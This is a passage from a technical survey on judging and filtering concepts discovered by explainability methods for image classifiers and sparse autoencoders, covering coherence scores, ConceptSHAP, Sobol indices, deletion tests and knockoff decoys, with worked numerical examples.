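*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) adds the coherence test that ACE lacks. Its method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), also crops photos where the network's activations are strong, to avoid creating noisy candidates.

Each entry of a convolutional layer's activation has a feature map, the grid of that entry's values across the image. ABC groups a photo's similar feature maps and averages each group, which leaves three to eight maps. It runs SLIC on each averaged map instead of the photo, again at three resolutions. From each map, it picks the segment that best covers the most active 5% while including little else, and cuts the surrounding rectangle out of the photo. The crops go through a version of the network that accepts any image size, so they don't need padding or stretching.

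Bianchi and colleagues go too far in describing the areas that ABC skips as unused in the prediction. A feature map records what a layer responds to, regardless of which class that response supports. Asphalt could activate several maps strongly without affecting the "police van" score.

To get from crops to concepts, ABC proceeds as follows:

1. Average each crop's activations over all positions, and factorize the resulting table with NMF for different numbers of concepts between 7 and 20.
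2. Represent each concept by the 50 crops with the largest amounts of it. The concept's internal similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these crops.
3. Choose the factorization whose concepts have the highest mean internal similarity.
4. Drop every concept with an internal similarity below 0.5.
5. Compute a vector for each remaining concept by subtracting the average activation of 500 random images from the average activation of the concept's 50 crops.
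6. Merge concepts whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85.

Bianchi and colleagues applied this to three image classifiers, with 500 photos per class. Filtering and merging reduced the number of candidates per class from 7–20 to 4–12.

For the class "volcano" in the classifier VGG-16, ABC marked one candidate as noise, and it is hard to tell what its crops have in common. ABC also merged the two candidates with the most similar vectors, both of which showed clouds and smoke. The merger makes the list shorter and easier to read, but it would hide an important difference if one candidate contained mostly smoke and the other mostly clouds, because smoke is evidence of a volcano and clouds are not.

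People matched ABC's concepts to examples more accurately than CRAFT's, and deleting ABC's top concept lowered the class score more than deleting CRAFT's. Both tests compare whole methods, so ABC's better crops may explain more of the improvement than its filter does.

Choosing the number of concepts before filtering can also leave fewer acceptable concepts. For example, one factorization might have eight concepts, seven with an internal similarity of 0.75 and one with 0.35, while another has twelve that all score 0.68. ABC chooses the first because its mean is higher, at 0.70, and then drops the bad concept, which leaves seven concepts when twelve acceptable ones were available. The mean also doesn't penalise duplicates. For "pineapple" in ResNet-50, three of the candidates were similar concepts of pineapple peel, which were left for the merging step.

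### Clarity

ABC compares crops in the activation space of the classifier it is explaining. It picks the 50 crops for their large amounts of one component in that same space, so some of their similarity comes from how they were selected. The alternative is to use a separate network, called an encoder, to compare them.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use versions of CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar activations. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the images that activate a neuron or other component most strongly, crops each to the part responsible, and encodes the crops. The component's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the encoded examples, each scaled to length 1, then

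$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

Thirty examples make 435 pairs, and a large network has many thousands of components. Dreyer and colleagues avoid the pairs with a shortcut that needs only the mean $m$ of the $n$ vectors. The sum of the vectors is $nm$, and its squared length is

$$n^2 \lVert m \rVert^2 = \sum_i u_i \cdot u_i + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j = n + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

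Subtracting $n$ and dividing by $n(n-1)$ gives

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{n \lVert m \rVert^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The two wheels and the patch of grass from the three-number layer have pairwise similarities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.19, which average 0.41. The same average can be computed from the squared length of their mean vector, 0.605, as (3 × 0.605 - 1)/2. The mean vector's length is close to 1 when the vectors point the same way and shorter when they are scattered, because scattered vectors largely cancel out. This shortcut also works for ABC's internal similarity, which differs only in the vectors it uses.

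Dreyer and colleagues note that clarity is low not only for noisy concepts but also for very abstract ones, whose examples seem unrelated at first glance. A filter on clarity will therefore favour "striped fur" over "things people use at a party", even if the network relies on both.

### The MonoSemanticity score

ABC always uses 50 examples, and SemanticLens needs a fixed number too. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, argue that no single number suits all features, because some are much more specialised than others. Their MonoSemanticity score uses every image in a large and varied collection but gives more weight to images that activate the feature strongly. They rescale the feature's activations so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1. If $\tilde{a}_i$ is the rescaled activation for image $i$, and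 $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$ according to an encoder, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde{a}_i \tilde{a}_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde{a}_i \tilde{a}_j}$$

A pair of images with activations of 1 and 0.8 has a weight of 0.8, while a pair with activations of 0.1 each has a weight of 0.01. One feature with a score of 0.9 responded most strongly to close-up photos of koalas.

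The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. This is probably a slip, because a feature active on 100 of 50,000 images could then never score above 0.000004, yet the paper reports scores up to 1.00.

Chiaburu and colleagues obtained average scores between 0.0004 and 0.106 for their SAEs, far below those in the original paper, and point out that they trained on patches rather than whole images. Dividing by the number of pairs could also explain the low values, since it shrinks the score of any feature that is active on few images. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, their ReLU SAEs, which have the most active features, scored highest, and their matching pursuit SAEs, which have the fewest, scored lowest. Pach and colleagues found the opposite trend among their own SAEs, whose average score rose from 0.07 with 50 active features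 per image to 0.37 with one. It would help to check which denominator the code uses before adopting a cut-off from one of these papers.

The rescaling also has a weakness, because a single odd photo can decide the score. If one image activates a feature ten times as strongly as each of ten others, the pairs that include it carry 69% of the total weight.

### When an average hides two groups

An average similarity can look acceptable even though a candidate mixes two unrelated things. Suppose 25 of a concept's 50 crops show wheels and 25 show police logos. The similarity is 0.9 between crops of the same kind and 0.2 between crops of different kinds. There are 600 pairs of the same kind and 625 mixed pairs, so the average is

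$$\frac{600 \times 0.9 + 625 \times 0.2}{1225} = 0.54$$

This candidate passes ABC's threshold of 0.5. With three equal groups instead of two, the average would drop to about 0.42 and the filter would reject it. A small group of unrelated crops is harder to detect. If 45 crops show wheels and five show logos, the average is 0.77.

SemanticLens measures this separately, as polysemanticity. The measure sorts the encoded examples into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. For the even mixture of wheels and logos, the sums have a similarity of 0.22, so the polysemanticity is 0.78.

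Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, allow for more than two groups. They developed their Visual Polysemanticity Score for concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict a set of concepts and then choose a class from those concepts alone. For each concept, they take the 15 images with the highest concept scores and encode the regions responsible with DINOv2. They then run K-means with two, three, four, five and six clusters and compute a silhouette score for each result. For a single example, the silhouette is

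$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all examples is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 when the clusters run into each other. If the best of the five results reaches a threshold, the concept counts as visually polysemantic. Alshami and colleagues report the share of such concepts at a range of thresholds instead of committing to one.

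The following table compares the three measures on 50 examples, split into two groups of 25. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Similarities | Average similarity | Polysemanticity in SemanticLens | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 within groups, 0.2 between them | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.54 for every pair | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.99 within groups, 0.95 between them | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

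The average doesn't distinguish the mixture of wheels and logos from a loose but single concept, while the other two measures do. In the last row, however, the silhouette wrongly flags two nearly identical groups, such as the same tyre photographed in two sizes, because it depends only on the ratio of the distances and not on how large they are. A filter could avoid this by flagging a concept only if the silhouette is high and the groups also differ by a minimum amount. When the filter finds two tight and distinct groups, splitting the candidate makes more sense than dropping it, since each half may be a good concept.

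Alshami and colleagues tested five models with automatically discovered concepts. Average similarity was low for all of them, yet at strict thresholds most concepts did not count as polysemantic. These results are compatible because examples can vary a lot without falling into separate groups. The two measures also use different images. The average covers the images on which a concept is active, while the Visual Polysemanticity Score covers only the top 15, which are likely to be the clearest examples.

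Fifteen images are not many to divide into up to six clusters. If a second meaning accounts for 10% of a concept's examples, a random sample of 15 would include none of them 21% of the time. The top 15 would leave them out more often if they activate the concept less strongly than the other examples.

### Merging similar vectors

To find duplicates, ABC compares the candidates' vectors, and SemanticLens compares the averages of their encoded examples.

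ABC's threshold of 0.85 applies to pairs, which leaves open whether to merge three concepts when A is similar to B and B is similar to C. A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees, so A and C could be 64 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.445. Requiring every pair in a merged group to pass the threshold would prevent this but would leave some duplicates.

ABC's vectors may also share a part that distinguishes their class in general, because each is the difference between crops from that class and random images from other classes. Suppose the vectors of two concepts each consist of this shared part plus a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles. If the shared part is 2.4 times as long as each concept's own part, the similarity is 5.76/6.76 = 0.85, which is at the threshold even though the concepts have nothing specific in common. Subtracting the average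 of random crops from the same class would remove most of the shared part.

Large dictionaries also make redundancy hard to summarise in a single number. Alshami and colleagues take the similarity of each SAE feature's direction to all the others, count negative values as zero, and subtract the average from 1. The SAEs they tested scored close to 1, which suggests little overlap. But a single duplicate barely changes an average over thousands of features. In a dictionary of 10,001 features, a feature with one exact duplicate and no other overlap would score 0.9999. Dreyer and colleagues instead use each component's similarity to its closest match, which would be 1 for that feature. A filter needs the closest match because the average doesn't show which candidates to merge.

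Even a correct match between two concepts may not justify merging them. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish, which an encoder represents similarly but which a network that has to tell the animals apart may use differently. In ABC, the most similar pair of candidates for "traffic light" in VGG-16 showed the bodies of traffic lights at different zoom levels. Merging these would be harmless for most purposes, but not for testing whether the network is sensitive to size.

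### Thresholds, layers and encoders

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85 by looking at the results and have no systematic way to choose them. A threshold that works well for one network may be useless for another, because unrelated examples don't always have a similarity near 0.

The wheel (4, 1, 0) and the grass (0, 1, 5) have a similarity of 0.05. Suppose another layer adds 3 to every number, giving (7, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 8). The difference between the two patches is the same, but their similarity is now 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, this layer would make almost any set of crops look coherent.

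Encoders differ in the same way. Pach and colleagues scored the features of SAEs trained on CLIP's image network and the network's ordinary neurons, which respond to many unrelated things. They used DINOv2 as the encoder and then repeated the analysis with a smaller CLIP model. The table shows the average scores for the last layer's neurons and for an SAE with four times as many features. The last column rescales the SAE score so that the ordinary neurons' score becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

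| Encoder | Ordinary neurons | SAE features | SAE features, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the average SAE feature passes with CLIP but falls far short with DINOv2. After rescaling, the two encoders nearly agree. Both also agreed with people about equally often on which of two neurons was more focused, so they differ more in scale than in ranking. Setting the threshold relative to the similarity of randomly chosen examples would make it much less arbitrary.

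An encoder can compare only what it has learned to distinguish. To study a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions. A general encoder might detect little difference between lesions, so every concept would look both coherent and redundant. Alshami and colleagues repeated their test for multiple groups with two other encoders, and the same kinds of models did better. That makes the comparison between models more trustworthy, but a filter has to assess individual concepts, and the encoders may disagree on those.

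The choice of layer affects the scores too. ABC uses the last convolutional layer. Activations of a class become more alike towards the output, so the same 50 crops might fail the threshold at an earlier layer. Pach and colleagues kept the encoder the same and found that otherwise comparable SAEs had an average score of 0.05 at layer 11 and 0.23 at layer 22. A single threshold for all layers would therefore remove most of the features from layer 11. Some of these may be good concepts that the score underrates, because the MonoSemanticity score compares whole images. A feature for a texture found on walls, dresses and fish would score low even if it responded to that texture consistently.

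### What happens to rare concepts

ACE's frequency conditions are meant to discard rare concepts. ABC has no such conditions, but it still tends to remove concepts that are very infrequent among 500 photos. Bianchi and colleagues assume that such concepts are unlikely to matter.

The reason is the fixed number of crops. Imagine that 6% of a class's photos contain the watermark, which makes 30 photos out of 500, and that each yields one crop of it. ABC represents the concept by 50 crops, so the other 20 have to show something else. If the similarity is 0.9 between two watermarks and 0.2 for every other pair, the average is

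$$\frac{435 \times 0.9 + 790 \times 0.2}{1225} = 0.45$$

ABC drops the watermark as incoherent, although 30 of its 50 examples are real and almost identical. With these similarities, a concept needs at least 33 real examples out of 50 to pass. The even mixture of wheels and logos is a worse concept, but it passes with a score of 0.54.

Using fewer crops or weighting them by activation would keep the watermark concept, but scores for rare concepts are unreliable either way. If an SAE feature is active on only two images, its MonoSemanticity score is the similarity of those two images. This may explain why Pach and colleagues found the most extreme scores in their largest dictionaries. In the dictionary with 64 times as many features as neurons, the best feature scored 1.00 and the worst about -0.1, while the average was lower than in much smaller dictionaries. Two nearly identical photos can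 produce a perfect score, so a ranking by coherence alone may be topped by features that scored well by chance.

Requiring a minimum number of examples would remove such accidents, but it would also remove any real concept that is equally rare. A more careful approach would be to test whether rare but coherent candidates change the network's predictions. For the watermark, the photos that contain it would be enough for this test.

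## Filtering by effect on the model's predictions

A cluster of asphalt segments can be coherent, common and unlike every other candidate, yet have no effect on the network's predictions. To detect this, a filter has to use the network's output. Some filters vary the amount of a concept and measure how the prediction changes. Others check how well the network can classify from the extracted concepts alone.

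### TCAV's significance test

To catch meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train each concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time, and compute a TCAV score from each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept unrelated to the class. To correct for multiple tests, they halve the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.025. In one layer, the test removed the concept "dotted", which had high scores for the class "zebra". Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

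The test is easy to pass with so many runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045. An average score of 0.52 is then more than four standard errors from 0.5, so the concept passes even though it barely matters.

Another problem is that the 500 vectors share the same concept examples. Suppose the rest of the network is linear and each concept vector is the average activation of the concept images minus that of a random batch. If the "concept" is a fixed set of random images, its average differs from the overall average by chance. All 500 vectors include that difference, so most of the scores are shifted in the same direction. In this simplified case, about 90% of such meaningless concepts would pass if the concept set and the random batches were the same size.

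*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones and compares this average with the average for random images. Random images are a more suitable baseline, but only if each random set goes through the same repeated training and counts as one observation.

Automatic discovery also multiplies the number of tests. Testing 25 candidates for each of 100 classes requires 2,500 tests. At a significance level of 0.025, about 60 useless concepts would pass by chance even if the test worked as intended.

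The TCAV score is little help in ranking concepts near the network's output. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the class score is a linear function of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image and every TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still not be enough to explain the prediction. Their completeness score measures how well the network can classify given only the information in a set of concepts.

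For each part of an input, they take the dot product of its activation with every concept vector and set small values to zero. A small additional network translates these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the original network classifies them. If $\mathrm{acc}(S)$ is the best accuracy this achieves with the concepts in $S$, $\mathrm{acc}(f)$ is the original network's accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, then

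$$\eta(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(S) - r}{\mathrm{acc}(f) - r}$$

For example, a network with 50 classes might have an accuracy of 0.90, while random guessing would get 0.02. If the network reaches an accuracy of 0.81 from the concepts alone, the completeness is (0.81 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.90.

MCD's completeness score shares its name with Yeh and colleagues' score but depends only on the class weights. Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels, so concepts don't score higher for reproducing the network's mistakes, which people often want explained. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by measuring how well the concepts recover the network's own outputs.

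To score individual concepts, Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For concept $i$ out of $m$,

$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!} \left[ \eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S) \right]$$

The bracket is the gain in completeness from adding concept $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $i$ when all $m$ concepts are put in random order, so $s_i$ is the average gain over all orders. The scores add up to the total completeness, and a concept that never changes the completeness gets a score of 0.

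Averaging over sets matters when concepts work only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether an odd number of $m$ concepts is present, and each is independently present half the time. Knowing all but one of them predicts the label no better than guessing, so the completeness is 0 until the last one is added. Testing each concept alone would drop them all, whereas ConceptSHAP gives each a score of $1/m$. According to Yeh and colleagues, TCAV might miss such concepts too, because it assumes a roughly linear relationship.

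ConceptSHAP can undervalue duplicate concepts. Suppose "wheel" contributes 0.5 to the completeness and "police logo" contributes 0.4. If the list contains two identical wheel concepts, each gets a score of 0.25, because each raises the completeness only when it is added before the other. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would drop both wheel concepts and keep only the logo concept.

Yeh and colleagues therefore had good reason to remove duplicates before computing the scores. They dropped one of any two concept vectors of length 1 whose dot product was above 0.95. In a network that classifies photos of 50 animal species, this reduced 70 concepts to 53, even though their discovery method already penalises similar vectors. The threshold is higher than ABC's merging threshold of 0.85, so less similar duplicates remain and still split their scores.

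Another difficulty is that 53 concepts form about nine quadrillion sets, so in practice the scores have to be estimated from a sample.

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness during discovery, by training the concept vectors to preserve the network's predictions. They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Participants looked at the closest examples of five discovered concepts and named the shape in each. On average, they identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with K-means and 3.0 with ACE. Only eight people tested each method, but the design isolates the value of using predictions, because the irrelevant shapes were as common as the relevant ones and could not be filtered out by frequency.

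In a test on film reviews, four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. One contained harsh phrases such as "wasting my time", and another milder criticism. Appending the harsh phrases to reviews lowered the average score for a positive review from 0.52 to 0.10, while the milder phrases lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.31 against 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps the network with weakly negative reviews. The difference may also be an estimation error, because the four published scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97.

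### Sobol indices in CRAFT

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues use Sobol indices instead of TCAV scores because neural network gradients are noisy, and get noisier the further the layer is from the output. Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs contribute to variation in its output.

To compute the indices, CRAFT takes its factorization $WH^\top$, multiplies the amount of each concept in $W$ by a random number between 0 and 1, and passes the altered activation through the rest of the network, $h$. If $M$ contains these random numbers and $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, the output is $Y = h((W \odot M)H^\top)$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

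$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all other concepts. The numerator holds the other concepts fixed, measures how much the output varies with concept $i$, and averages this over many settings of the others. An unused concept gets an index of 0.

If the output is the sum of two concepts' contributions, 3 and 1, their indices are 9/10 and 1/10, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. This makes the leading concept look more dominant than it is. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the class score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount.

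The total index includes interactions between concepts, unlike a test that varies one concept while leaving the rest unchanged. If the output is the product of the two random numbers, each concept gets an index of 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

Splitting a concept distorts the scores more here than in ConceptSHAP. Suppose "wheel" contributes 3 and "police logo" 2, which gives indices of 0.69 and 0.31. If the factorization splits the wheel into two concepts that contribute 1.5 each, their indices are 0.26 each and the logo's rises to 0.47. The logo now ranks first, and the wheel's total has fallen from 0.69 to 0.53.

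### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance and records how quickly the prediction deteriorates. An insertion test starts with nothing and adds them in the same order. Researchers mainly use these tests to compare rankings, but the tests can also show where a ranking could be cut off.

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 validation images from ACE's 100 classes. They segmented each image, assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar example, and then added or removed the segments of one concept after another. Adding the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

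None of ACE's incoherent concepts ranked in the top five for these classes, so a filter that kept only the top five concepts per class would have removed them all. It would not have removed duplicates such as the three ocean surfaces.

The network could often recognize a class even when its concepts weren't in their usual arrangement. Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network correctly classified more than 80% of these collages for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes.

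Fel and colleagues delete concepts from the activations instead of from the image, by setting their amounts to zero before the rest of the network runs. On more than 100,000 images, deleting concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than deleting them in the order of their TCAV scores, and inserting them in that order raised it faster. However, Sobol indices have an advantage in this test because they are also computed by reducing the amounts of concepts.

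Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT on 5,000 images from ten classes. Both methods map where each concept appears in an image. They blanked out the areas where the map exceeded its 95th percentile, first for all concepts cumulatively and then for each one separately. The two methods had similar curves, except for a larger drop for ABC's top concept. ABC's shorter list was therefore not obviously less faithful, but the result doesn't show that the dropped candidates had no effect. If the percentile applies to each image separately, the test also removes about 5% of every image, even those without the concept.

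### Building the predictions into the factorization

Sobol indices and deletion in the activations are both limited because they measure the effect of concepts on the reconstructed activation, and the network's prediction from it may differ from its prediction from the original. NMF penalises reconstruction errors of the same length equally, even when their effects on the class score differ. With the class weights (0.5, 0.2, -0.3) for "police van", an error of length 1 at right angles to the weights leaves the class score unchanged, while one of the same length along the weights changes it by 0.62.

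Most reconstruction errors seem to be harmless. Kůr and colleagues proved that the error in the output is at most the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant, which reflects the direction to which the rest of the network is most sensitive. When they tested five ways of extracting concepts from ResNet-50, the actual error was a quarter of this limit just before the final layer and a tenth at an earlier point. But in *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found that reconstruction severely damaged predictions for some classes. When they took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network recognised only 40% of the trains.

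Their method, FACE, adds a second term to the NMF objective:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - WH^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A) \,\|\, p(WH^\top)\big)$$

Here $p$ stands for the class probabilities that the network computes from an activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with 0 for identical sets:

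$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If the original probabilities for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1, and the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. The predicted class is the same, so accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference.

Bhusal and colleagues extracted 25 concepts per class from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). The table shows their results for ResNet-34. The insertion score is high if adding only a few concepts restores accuracy, and the deletion score is high if removing only a few makes accuracy drop sharply.

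| Images | Method | KL divergence | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
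| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE did best on all three measures, but its reconstruction error was higher than ICE's. Its weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. On ImageNet and COCO, a weight of 0.00001 was enough to improve the deletion and insertion scores, while weights of 1,000 or more made them sharply worse. On CelebA, which has only four classes in these tests, the scores kept improving up to a weight of about 100,000.

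The new term applies to all 25 concepts together, so FACE can still return concepts that have no effect, and it seems to return many. Bhusal and colleagues report how unequally importance is distributed, using the Gini index, which is 0 if all concepts are equally important and close to 1 if one concept has all the importance. On ImageNet, the index was 0.895, which is about what it would be if two or three concepts were equally important and the rest had no importance. The true distribution is probably less extreme, because the importance scores are Sobol indices, which exaggerate differences. Even so, FACE's output would need a filter afterwards.

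High deletion scores also don't guarantee that the leading concepts mean anything. A vector that pointed along the class weights would do very well in a deletion test whatever its examples looked like. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept shows hair, while FACE's shows facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. They may be right, but they acknowledge that they didn't run a user study, so we don't know whether people can recognise FACE's concepts.

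### Distilling a core of SAE features

Shapley values and Sobol indices are too slow to compute for dictionaries with tens of thousands of features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use an approximation that needs only activations and gradients. They apply it to Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries are nested. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and each larger one adds features. This encourages the first features to be general and reduces absorption.

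For each word or word piece $u$ in a text, let $g_u$ be the gradient of the language model's next-word error with respect to the activation. Feature $j$ has a strength of $a_{u,j}$ there and a direction $d_j$ of length 1. Its score is

$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\big(\, |a_{u,j} \; g_u \cdot d_j| \,\big)$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over all sampled positions $u$. The product estimates how much the error would change if the feature were removed. Martin-Linares and Ling then repeat the following cycle:

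1. Train a Matryoshka SAE that includes the current core, a set of features that is available to every nested dictionary.
2. Score the features in the core and the smallest dictionary.
3. Keep the fewest features that account for 90% of the total score. They form the next core.
4. Copy the vectors that detect these features into a new SAE, freeze them, and reset everything else to random values.

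After seven cycles on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 197 features were in both of the last two cores. The other 99.7% of the full dictionary's roughly 65,000 features aren't necessarily noise, because features outside the core and the smallest dictionary never received a score. The repeated selection isn't independent evidence either, because each cycle starts with the previous core's detection vectors.

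The percentile excludes rare features. If a feature is active at fewer than 1% of positions, its 99th percentile is 0, however much it affects the model when active. With 320 active features per position, the average feature in this dictionary is active at about 0.5% of positions. Features in the smallest dictionary are probably active more often, but rare ones would still score 0.

The distilled core contains useful features. When Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a random core of the same size, the SAE almost stopped using that core, whereas an SAE trained with the distilled core kept using it. New SAEs built around the 197 features also did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark measures, including absorption, but their auto-interpretation scores dropped sharply when few features were active at a time. Selecting features for their effect on predictions evidently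 doesn't ensure that people or language models can describe them.

The core also depends on the settings. With 20 to 80 active features per position, few features carried over from one cycle to the next, and with 640, training failed. Martin-Linares and Ling note that removing each feature and measuring the change would be more direct than their approximation but would take more computation.

### When a concept without effect is not noise

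A concept can appear to have no effect because another one compensates for it. Suppose the network can recognise a police van by either its logo or its blue lights alone. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so a filter that tests them one at a time drops both. Insertion, by contrast, misses concepts that work only together. The table shows how each test scores the logo in an image that contains both concepts, assuming the class score is either 0 or 1.

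| What the network requires | Effect of deleting the logo | Effect of inserting only the logo | Shapley value of the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo or lights | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logo and lights | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lights only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Shapley value separates the useless logo from the other two cases. A solution that needs less computation is to drop one candidate at a time and recompute the effects after each removal. Once the logo is removed, deleting the lights changes the prediction, so the filter keeps them. The explanation would still omit that the network can also use the logo. This omission is harmless for exact duplicates but not for two different concepts.

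Deletion can also make a useless concept seem important, because it produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a filter blanks out the asphalt in a photo, the class score may drop because of the black area rather than the missing asphalt. Blanking out a random area of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the deletion itself. Deleting a concept from the activations avoids black areas, but setting "wheel" to zero while leaving the rest of the van intact may create an activation that no real photo would produce. Lowering the concept to a level found in other images would be a milder change.

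A concept's effect also depends on the class. A network that doesn't use asphalt to recognise a police van may still use it to recognise a racing car. Asphalt would then be irrelevant to the explanation for police vans but not noise in the network, so a filter should record the class for which it found no effect. Yeh and colleagues compute a separate ConceptSHAP score for each class for a similar reason.

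Some concepts that pass the filter are ones the developers would not want the network to rely on. Yeh and colleagues found a grass concept that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. In Fel and colleagues' example of the astronaut mistaken for a shovel, the most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photos of people shovelling snow. Bianchi and colleagues explain that VGG-16 labelled a volcano as a traffic light because it had associated overhead cables and cars on the road with traffic lights.

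Someone cleaning up the list by hand might delete these background concepts because they look like clutter, and that would hide the reason for the mistakes. A filter based on predictions keeps them because the network uses them, but it can't determine whether the network should use them.

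## Testing with decoys, random directions and planted concepts

A drop of 0.1 in a class score or an internal similarity of 0.6 means little until we know what a worthless candidate concept would score. Researchers can measure this by testing candidates whose status they know in advance. They can pair each candidate with a decoy that is irrelevant by construction, replace learned directions with random ones, or build data from concepts they chose and check which ones a discovery method returns.

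### Decoys for SAE features

Useless candidates can pass TCAV's significance test by chance, and more of them will in a large dictionary. At a significance level of 0.05, about 1,600 of 32,000 irrelevant SAE features would pass. Geneticists face the same multiple testing problem when they screen thousands of genes for links to a disease, and they handle it by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong picks among everything they keep. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) proposed screening concept directions in the same way. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for SAE features using model-X knockoffs, a method that adds a decoy for every feature.

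Knockoffs need two properties. Swapping any of the features with their knockoffs must not change the joint distribution of all the columns. Once we know the real features, the knockoffs must also carry no further information about the label, which is automatic if we generate them without looking at the labels.

For a single feature $X$ with mean 0, variance 1 and a normal distribution, the recipe is

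$$\tilde{X} = (1 - s)X + \sqrt{2s - s^2}\; u$$

where $u$ is random noise with variance 1 and $s$ controls how far the decoy departs from the original. With $s = 0.5$, the decoy is half the original plus noise with a variance of 0.75. Its total variance is 1, like the original's, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. For many features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same recipe becomes

$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UL^\top, \qquad LL^\top = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

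where $U$ is random noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with $s$ in every diagonal position. The knockoffs then have the same covariances with each other as the originals do.

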